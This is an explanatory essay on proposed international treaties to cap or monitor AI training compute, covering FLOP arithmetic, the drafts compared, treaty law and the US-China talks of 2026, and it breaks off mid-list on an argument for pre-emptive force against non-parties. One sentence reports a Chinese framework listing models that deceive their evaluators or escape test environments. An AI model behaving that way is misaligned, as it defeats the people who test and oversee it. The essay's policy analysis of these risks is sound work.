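# International agreements on AI training compute: who must consent, how they fit with earlier commitments, and how they can be changed or replaced

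## What a training-compute agreement would limit, and where diplomacy stands

Under an international agreement on AI training compute, states would cap, license or monitor the computation that developers use to train AI systems. In training, which takes place before a model goes into general use, a developer runs data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips. Researchers and campaigners have published drafts of such an agreement since 2023, but none is in force. Much of the difficulty is legal and diplomatic. States would have to settle whose consent the agreement needs, how it fits with their existing commitments, and how to revise its figures when they become outdated.

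### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most draft agreements would limit this total. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is a different unit, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

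The sum is short:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

A chip's utilisation is the share of its rated speed that it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that drafters use as a yardstick. Each is rated at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the 1,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about three days.

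The developer can plan every factor in that product before the run begins, so an authority can ask for the figure in advance and refuse permission, which is a large part of the appeal of regulating by compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them regulate by training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, an empirical pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Compute also comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, and officials can find, count and withhold those chips.

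The alternatives to training compute are harder to use. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rises and falls with training compute but is more difficult to monitor. There is no standard measure of training data quality. Regulators care about capability, and the campaign group PauseAI included expected capabilities in its threshold, but it conceded that they are hard to predict and that the rule might be hard to enforce. Testing a model directly is possible only once the model exists, and the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

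Some researchers in the review conclude that compute is a poor stand-in for risk, and scaling laws are observations about past models that are not guaranteed to hold for future ones. There is also no agreement on whether to count only the main training run or to add the compute that developers use to refine the model later and run it for users. Defenders usually argue that a compute threshold works as an initial filter, picking out the models that deserve a closer look. This seems right for a monitored threshold, above which developers must report a run, get approval for it or accept supervision. The argument is weaker for a compute cap, above which training is prohibited, because models above a cap are banned without a closer look, whether or not they are dangerous. Someone who supports a cap has to believe either that few large models are harmless or that stopping the harmless ones is an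 acceptable loss.

### The drafts compared

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains the earliest full treaty text among the drafts considered here. Each party would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, civilian or military, and would regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP through measures such as risk assessments and outside audits. The text is now mainly of historical interest, and two of its details are out of date. Its definitions count only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do much of their training with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading would exclude much of their work. The prohibition also covers possession and use, which made sense when few systems were above the limit but would now outlaw models that anyone can download.

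Miotti's draft would also ban human-level AI, regardless of how much compute was used. It defines the term but provides no test for it, which helps show why the draft includes compute figures.

The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the cap of 10^24 FLOP but applies it only to new training, so existing models could stay in use. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be exempt from both. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

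They chose a cautious cap, reasoning that nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system. The cap is low by current standards. By the estimates they use, training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which they describe as near the frontier but not at it. Comparison with past models may be a poor guide to how restrictive the cap would be, because developers get more capability from the same compute as algorithms improve.

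Two further limits fill gaps in the main cap. The first caps post-training, the further training that developers apply to a finished model, for instance to make it better at reasoning, at 10^23 FLOP. Without this limit, a developer could add almost another 10^24 FLOP to an existing model that already exceeds the main cap. The second bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

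Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the hardware limit is a good backup to the main cap. But they would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months and 10^22 in 18 days. An owner who stays within the hardware limit could therefore run jobs that legally require approval, or even approach the post-training cap, without an inspector present. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the chips' speed and halves these times.

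Scholefield and colleagues propose a more permissive approach, which they call a conditional treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risks looked unacceptable. This answers the objection about harmless models, because crossing the threshold would not by itself stop a project, but it depends on the same evaluations that the review itself calls immature.

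*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compiles the thresholds of eight proposals. Four are studies of verification and do not set a number. The others are the MIRI draft and the 2025 editions of three texts: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). In the table below, the figures for those three texts and for MIRI's post-training cap come from this compilation.

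| Draft | Training prohibited above | Regulated, licensed or monitored above | Limits on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | States report large concentrations of chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | No automatic ban; overseers may order a pause | A compute threshold that triggers audits | |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
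| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | | |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

Miotti's name is on two caps that differ by a factor of a thousand, so "the Miotti threshold" is ambiguous without a date. The monitored thresholds differ even more, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25.

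A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop more training runs than a cap of 10^27, but far more states would have runs to police. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months, which only a few companies could manage. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need 1,000 H100s for a month. At the price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips cost about $31 million, which many firms and most governments could afford.

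Checking compliance would depend on monitoring and tracing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this into stopping prohibited jobs inside monitored facilities, steering newly made chips into those facilities, and finding the chips that are already elsewhere. Inside a known facility, inspectors can keep watch, measure power and network traffic, and as a last resort switch the machines off. New chips are traceable because few companies can make them. Hidden chips are the weak point. Satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, though this figure rests on a single analysis, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. Those 100 chips would perform more than 10^24 FLOP in under ten months. A low cap would therefore rely much more on declarations, sales records and informants than on satellites.

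### From a draft to a binding treaty

Private authors wrote all of these texts, which bind nobody. To turn one into law, governments would first negotiate a common text, which their representatives would then sign. For most major treaties, a signature records support for the text and an intention to go further. The obligations come later, with ratification, in which a state formally declares its consent to be bound, usually after some approval at home. A state that did not sign in time can normally join by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

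A treaty takes effect only when it meets its own entry-into-force condition, typically a minimum number of ratifications or ratification by certain listed states. It then binds only the states that have ratified it, which are called its parties. Under Miotti's Article XIII, the treaty takes effect 60 days after any two states have ratified it, so a global compute cap could become law between two countries that have no large data centres.

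The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets the background rules for how states make, interpret, change and end written agreements under international law, whatever those agreements are called. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. A government that signed a compute cap and then rushed to complete a very large training run before ratifying it would have a weak legal case.

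China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The Convention's rules would therefore apply between the two countries as custom, not as treaty law. This usually makes little difference, but it could matter if they disputed whether a particular rule is custom. Negotiators can avoid that dispute by writing the rule they want into the agreement itself.

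Governments also make political commitments, promises that are not binding in international law and need no ratification. They are quicker to make and easier to drop than binding agreements. What the United States and China announced about AI in 2026 appears to be a political commitment.

### The talks of 2026

The current round of diplomacy began with President Trump's state visit to China in May. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post.

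The idea became slightly more concrete during President Xi's visit to Washington in late September. The two sides agreed on a dialogue about risks and benefits, and on a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts match almost clause for clause, with two differences. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council "in" November, which is trivial. The White House also wrote "Super Intelligence" throughout, where the State Council wrote "AI".

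CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the new term "superintelligence". China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said it respected it, in a statement that appears in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This difference is tolerable in a press release, but it would cause serious problems in a treaty's definitions article. The published drafts use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical future system, while the White House uses it for AI in general, so a ban on developing superintelligence would mean very different things under the two definitions.

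The incident channel also leaves basic questions open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the line. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why a line could still help: if AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The channel deals with what happens after something goes wrong with a model and does not limit what anyone trains. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes."

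The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout of the meeting; the US had not published a readout when that article appeared. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over China's objections.

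On 20 November, after the American delegation had returned home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone, as he had previously argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

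The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a second understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence, so the scope is unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements. Oral agreements can still bind states under other rules, but it would be hard to hold anyone to this one because its wording exists only in one minister's television interview.

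None of these announcements contains a compute cap, a monitored threshold or a duty to report training runs. The closest subject the two governments have raised is probably model testing. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. In the same preview of the summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The later talk of guardrails is some evidence against his view, but it is weak because Trump has also said, according to VOA, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

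## Which states must agree

The talks of 2026 involved two governments. Whether two are enough depends on which kind of consent is at issue.

Legally, an agreement needs the consent of only the states it will bind. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state unless that state consents, so any two governments could agree to a compute cap without asking anyone else. In practice, the cap also needs the consent of the critical states, meaning those without whose participation it would fail in its purpose. A moral test is broader and includes everyone whom dangerous AI could harm, as well as everyone who would lose the benefits of models that developers may no longer train.

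An agreement can pass some of the three tests and fail others. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. During the negotiations, Arms Control Today's *Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft* reported that the United States, most of its NATO allies and the other nuclear-armed states were expected to keep boycotting the talks. The treaty took effect in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. It is valid law and has broad support, but it has not removed any warheads. By contrast, a compute cap between only the United States and China would have a large practical effect but very little claim to represent other states.

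Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers prefer international agreements to national rules partly because harms from AI cross borders. If so, people in Nigeria or Brazil have a stake in whether a cap exists and where it is set. They would also lose some of AI's benefits, since Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities.

Taken literally, though, the moral test is impossible to pass. Some governments do not represent their people, and if every state had to agree, one refusal would leave all the others unprotected. The current situation also fails the test, because no developer asked for the world's consent before training a frontier model. It seems more reasonable to read the test as a claim to be heard and to share in the benefits than as a claim to a veto.

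### The critical states

A state can be critical because developers train frontier models there, because it hosts the data centres, or because its companies make the chips or the machines that make them.

The United States and China clearly belong in the first group. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Based on these rough estimates, a two-country deal would probably work for only a limited time.

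States that host chips matter because developers can use chips in another country. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one jurisdiction whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Unless all three jurisdictions have the relevant prohibition, the company may be able to avoid it. A state such as the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building very large data centres, could therefore be critical to an agreement even without a leading AI developer of its own.

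The chip makers are few. According to Scher and colleagues:

- Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
- Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to keep them supplied with data. The largest are South Korean.

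China's domestic supply chain also makes some notable AI chips, so the other makers could slow China down but not cut it off. Controlling production also doesn't address chips already in use. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the total.

The number of critical states depends on the cap, since most governments could afford to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP but few could break one of 10^27. The list would also grow over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh as much compute after three years. This is one reason their draft restricts research on algorithms as well as training.

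Researchers at MIRI have argued that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption, as long as its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. This is plausible for non-members that have to import their chips, but much less plausible for a non-member that can make its own. China's participation is hard to replace for this reason.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it cannot easily sign a treaty. It is not a member of the United Nations, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China claims it. China would almost certainly refuse to join an agreement that listed Taiwan as a state party, and Taiwan would almost certainly not accept that China's ratification covered TSMC's factories.

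Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the principles of an AI agreement and open its sites to inspectors. The proposal copies an arrangement from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it has repeatedly stated that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement that includes the United States.

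Taiwan's safeguards arrangement is a real precedent, but a weaker one than they suggest. They describe Taiwan as adhering to the NPT without having signed it, which appears to be a mistake. The government in Taipei signed in 1968 and ratified in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations. The arrangement therefore preserved commitments Taiwan had made before it lost that seat, whereas a compute agreement would have to create new ones.

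The choice of inspector is also a problem. The IAEA is an international agency with staff from many countries. In the MIRI draft, the agreement's own technical body coordinates the monitoring of chip factories, but it must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so inspection reports on TSMC would go to Beijing. Taiwan would have good reasons to refuse, and so might TSMC's customers.

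The draft's trade rules make Taiwan's position worse. Only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and sales of chip-making equipment to anyone outside a party state face a presumption of denial. Read literally, these rules would stop ASML from supplying TSMC unless Taiwan received an exemption or counted as part of China. Negotiators would have to write the exemption into the text, because China could veto it if it were left to later decisions.

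The World Trade Organization admits customs territories as well as states, so Taiwan was able to join in 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". A compute agreement could similarly admit any territory with its own export controls on chips. That would give Taiwan obligations and a say in decisions without settling whether it is a state. Beijing accepted this arrangement for trade but might well resist giving Taiwan a role in a security agreement.

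### A council of two

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later. Those two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt and pay for the budget, appoint the head of the technical body and approve inspections of suspected sites. All the council's proactive decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

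Other parties would have very little say. The Council could invite them to its debates, and they could recommend amendments, which it could ignore. They would still take on the same duties. If a French company wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve in writing at the training site, and either could refuse.

The consensus rule also lets the Council's two members, the United States and China, each block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because such inspections need the consent of the whole Council. No other party could do this. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by letting the United States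 and China use their own intelligence agencies to check on each other. Smaller parties without such agencies would have to trust the results.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it reflects who has power over AI now and because the agreement can respond faster when fewer governments have to approve a change. The argument for speed is serious, since a threshold might be out of date within a year. The partial test-ban treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, shows how quickly a small group can agree. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the text in less than two weeks, and more than 100 states later joined. But France and China, which had no part in the negotiation, refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

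An earlier proposal from MIRI's team was much closer to the United Nations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have let any party propose amendments and any party block them. Article III would have created a governing council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, would have chosen the elected members and set overall policy. The council would have taken most decisions by majority, and no member would have had a veto, so eight elected members could have ordered an inspection of an American or Chinese laboratory against the votes of both governments. It is hard to imagine either government ratifying such a treaty.

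Falling back to two members makes sense on the practical test, but it has drawbacks. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined outside the United Nations. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India argued that governance should also secure access to AI for all, especially in the Global South. Premier Li Qiang of China warned in 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. China would therefore have to explain why it had joined a council with only two members.

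States that resent an agreement can undermine it. India refused to join the NPT largely because the treaty gives five states a status it denies to everyone else, and India later built its own bomb. States asked to give up advanced training on the word of two rivals might react the same way, or join and then enforce the rules half-heartedly.

Scher and colleagues leave the Council open to expansion, naming states with significant power or specific leverage over AI as possible members. They write that the Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors (which they call the NPT's). That board has 35 members, some chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and the rest elected by region, and it votes by majority with no vetoes. This comparison seems to support a larger council than theirs. A reasonable middle course would add the main chip-making countries and a few elected members, and keep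 the American and Chinese vetoes over the cap but not over inspections.

### When the agreement would take effect

Negotiators can write the practical test into the treaty as a condition for its entry into force. The MIRI draft has no such condition, although some of its deadlines run from entry into force, including the 120 days that states have to move their chips into declared facilities. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a condition takes effect once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. This default works well for two negotiating states, but if there were 50, any one of them could delay the treaty indefinitely by withholding its consent.

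Earlier treaties have used several kinds of condition:

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Further condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 43 | Must include the US, the UK and the Soviet Union | In force 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | 11 | Two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | In force 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 | All 44 are named in an annex | Not in force |
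| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 55 | 55% of industrialised parties' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | In force 2005 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | In force 2016 |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | 50 | None | In force 2021 |

A simple count of ratifications is a poor condition for bringing a compute cap into force. When the draft nuclear ban treaty required 40 ratifications, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) objected that 40 countries with little involvement in nuclear security could meet the condition. The final text raised the number to 50 without requiring any particular states to ratify, so the objection still applied. It applies even more strongly to Miotti's draft, which any two states could bring into force.

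A condition based on shares, such as Kyoto's, is better at bringing in the states that matter, but it can give some of them unexpected bargaining power. The United States, which produced about 36% of the relevant emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The other states produced 64%, but without Russia's 17% they had only 47%, less than the protocol required, so it could not take effect until Russia agreed. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had settled terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, China and the United States together had about 38% of emissions, so the agreement could have entered into force without either of them, though nearly everyone else would have had to ratify.

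If a state has a share *s* of the total, the others can reach at most 1 − *s*, so the state is necessary only if the condition is higher than that. Suppose the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and all other states 10%. Any condition above 25% makes the United States necessary, but China is necessary only if the condition is above 85%. The United States could meet an 80% condition with half of the other states' compute and no Chinese participation. If the condition is between 85% and 90%, the United States and China could meet it without anyone else.

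Those shares are close to the ones in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which found 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The paper's data stop in March 2025 and cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be quite different. This uncertainty is an argument against a compute-based condition. The Montreal Protocol could rely on reasonable estimates of chemical consumption, but governments keep some data centres secret, and a state could dispute the count to delay the treaty. If China's share fell to 8%, even a condition requiring agreement from states with 90% of compute could be met without China. A compute-based condition also gives almost no weight to Taiwan or the Netherlands, which are important because of what they make.

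Naming the critical states avoids these problems only if the list is short. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors ratify it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of them had not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. If each state on a list had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 90% for a list of two and only about 10% for a list of 44. Real decisions are not independent, and for the test-ban treaty this probably makes ratification by all 44 even less likely, because Pakistan is waiting for India and several others are waiting for the United States.

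The best entry-into-force condition for a compute cap is probably close to the NPT's. The treaty would require ratification by the United States and China by name, plus a modest number of other states that must include the main chip-making countries. Either government could then stop the treaty from taking effect, but both can do that in practice anyway. Either could also ratify first without the risk of being bound before its rival.

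### Reservations

A reservation is a statement a state makes when it signs, ratifies or otherwise joins a treaty, to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. It is a reservation whatever the state calls it, so a "declaration" by China on joining that the cap did not apply to its military would be one. A state that announced the same thing two years after joining would be in breach unless the other parties agreed to the change.

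The MIRI draft has no clause on reservations, so the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply. They allow a reservation unless it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each agreed to it on the understanding that all would apply it in full, a reservation needs the acceptance of every party. If the treaty creates an international organisation, a reservation needs the acceptance of the organisation's competent body, presumably the Executive Council in this case. Both rules make reservations difficult, but leave much open to dispute.

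A reservation also releases other states from the same duty towards the state that made it. If the United States exempted its military data centres from inspection, China could refuse to let the United States inspect Chinese military data centres. The sites that the other government worries about most would be exempted first.

Allowing reservations could help more states to join. That may justify them for secondary provisions, such as the MIRI draft's promise of asylum for whistleblowers, which some countries' immigration laws could make difficult to keep. But it would make more sense to prohibit reservations to the cap, the reporting duties and inspections. The Montreal, Kyoto and Paris agreements prohibit reservations altogether, and the test-ban treaty prohibits them for its main text. States that need special treatment can negotiate it openly. The draft already provides for less intrusive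 inspections at sensitive sites, for example, and everyone can read those terms before joining.

### How willing are Washington and Beijing?

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risk for several years, with limited results. The first formal talks took place in Geneva in 2024, and the Los Angeles Times described them in May 2026, drawing on accounts from four people who attended. The American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap.

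He also described one exception, the two governments' November 2024 agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That agreement shows that China will accept some limits, although it required neither side to give up anything it was known to want. A cap on training would restrict something both countries are spending heavily on.

Analysts disagree about how much China cares about the race to build human-level AI. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told the Los Angeles Times that China sees several races and puts most of its effort into applying AI across its economy. If that is right, China would give up relatively little by accepting a cap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Kennedy's account. He thinks China is behind because its laboratories lack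 computing power, and noted that some of their leaders have said they may never catch up. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a suspicion in Washington that the focus on applications might be cover for a hidden programme. Even if false, that suspicion would be an obstacle to an agreement, because it could persuade American officials that China would cheat.

China's official statements have come somewhat closer to American concerns. In a September 2026 interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao noted that a recent Chinese government framework lists models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. The framework is guidance, not binding law, but it treats these risks as real. US Treasury Secretary Bessent has also said that the two countries need to discuss uncontrollable AI agents.

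Beijing has been less receptive to slowing down. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman responded to American AI executives' calls to pace frontier development by saying that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao read this as an objection to the framing, not a position on any particular limit. One of those executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had combined his call with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China, a combination that fits Sullivan's description of a trap well.

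The United States is reluctant mainly because of its lead. Aalok Mehta, also of CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win. The two governments have since agreed to a formal dialogue, but the reasoning he described remains. The Los Angeles Times also described a pattern in earlier talks, in which China claims to be behind and then wins concessions. Washington now believes, for example, that the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage.

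Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would cede the American technological lead. China could also object, because the draft would let existing models stay in use and the best of them are American. A cap would therefore deny the United States the chance to extend its lead and China the chance to close the gap. Each government would have to believe that the danger of continuing was worse than that loss, and neither has yet said so publicly.

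## States that refuse to join

Even if the United States and China overcame these doubts, other states could still refuse to join. The parties could penalize them for refusing, but could not make a compute cap binding on a state that had rejected it.

### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. This is one of the most settled rules in international law. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the parallel rule for international organisations, notes that the drafters hardly argued about the principle and mostly debated its consequences and exceptions.

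Articles 35 to 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cover states outside a treaty. An outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts in writing. Rights are easier to give because an outside state is presumed to agree to them, so a treaty could offer every state access to approved AI models without waiting for replies. Once an outside state has accepted an obligation, ending or changing it normally requires the consent of both the parties and that state. A state that hosts large data centres but does not want to join a treaty run by the United States and China could use these rules to accept only inspections at named sites.

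A treaty rule can also bind states that never joined if it becomes customary international law. A state that consistently objected while the rule was forming is generally exempt, though, and the states that refused to join would probably be the ones objecting. A general duty not to build uncontrollable AI might one day become custom, but a specific figure such as 10^24 FLOP almost certainly would not.

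None of these rules requires the parties to trade with outsiders. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo against Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, because a state may end trade unless a treaty requires it to continue. Many states have trade treaties that limit this freedom. Where no such treaty applies, the parties may refuse to sell chips to any outsider.

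### Benefits and trade restrictions

The least coercive way to widen participation is to offer members benefits. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, with technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Costs would be highest at the start, when a few members would have to monitor many non-members, and the team expects the United States and China to bear most of them.

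It would also penalize states that stay out. Parties would withhold AI chips and chip-making machines from them and ban imports of AI services developed there, since those services could undercut companies that pay for compliance. The parties' citizens and companies could not fund, teach or equip prohibited research anywhere, so moving a laboratory abroad would not get around the ban.

Scher and colleagues go further by requiring authorisation to sell other advanced chips to outsiders. MIRI's earlier version defined advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which would include most phone processors. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside party states over the internet, although Scher and colleagues suggest ending this access if necessary.

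The best precedent for such restrictions is the Montreal Protocol. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them as well. The treaty exempted non-parties that submitted data showing they complied with the controls. The MIRI draft states no such exemption for a non-party that obeys the cap. Adding one would be sensible, particularly for Taiwan.

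By 2009 every state had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Its trade restrictions probably helped, and South Korea, which joined in 1992, is usually cited as a country they persuaded. But their effect is hard to separate from that of the fund the parties created in 1990 to help developing countries comply. The fund had an initial budget of $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, chiefly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Companies were also developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, so a country that joined could keep its refrigerators running. A state that gives up frontier training has no equivalent substitute, though access to existing models would replace some of what it loses.

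The nuclear record is less encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, though the MIRI team calls it and Iran good examples of how to deal with states that defy a worldwide norm. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, had required most buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under international safeguards. In 2008 it exempted India, a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporters tend to make exceptions for a large market or a useful ally, and they would be tempted to do the same with AI chips.

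The MIRI team expects export controls to become more effective over time as outsiders' chips wear out and become obsolete. Better algorithms would have the opposite effect. If an outsider lost a fifth of its chips each year while the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three, its effective training compute would still grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than this example assumes once the parties stopped their own research, and the team thinks a state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That seems reasonable for a state that has to import its chips.

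### The claim to act against non-parties

If these measures failed and a non-party began developing superintelligence, Article XII of the MIRI draft would let any party intervene, in the last resort by force. Scher and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. The development of superintelligence anywhere on earth would threaten every party.
2. States have a right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.
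3. The threat is so large and could develop so fast that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.
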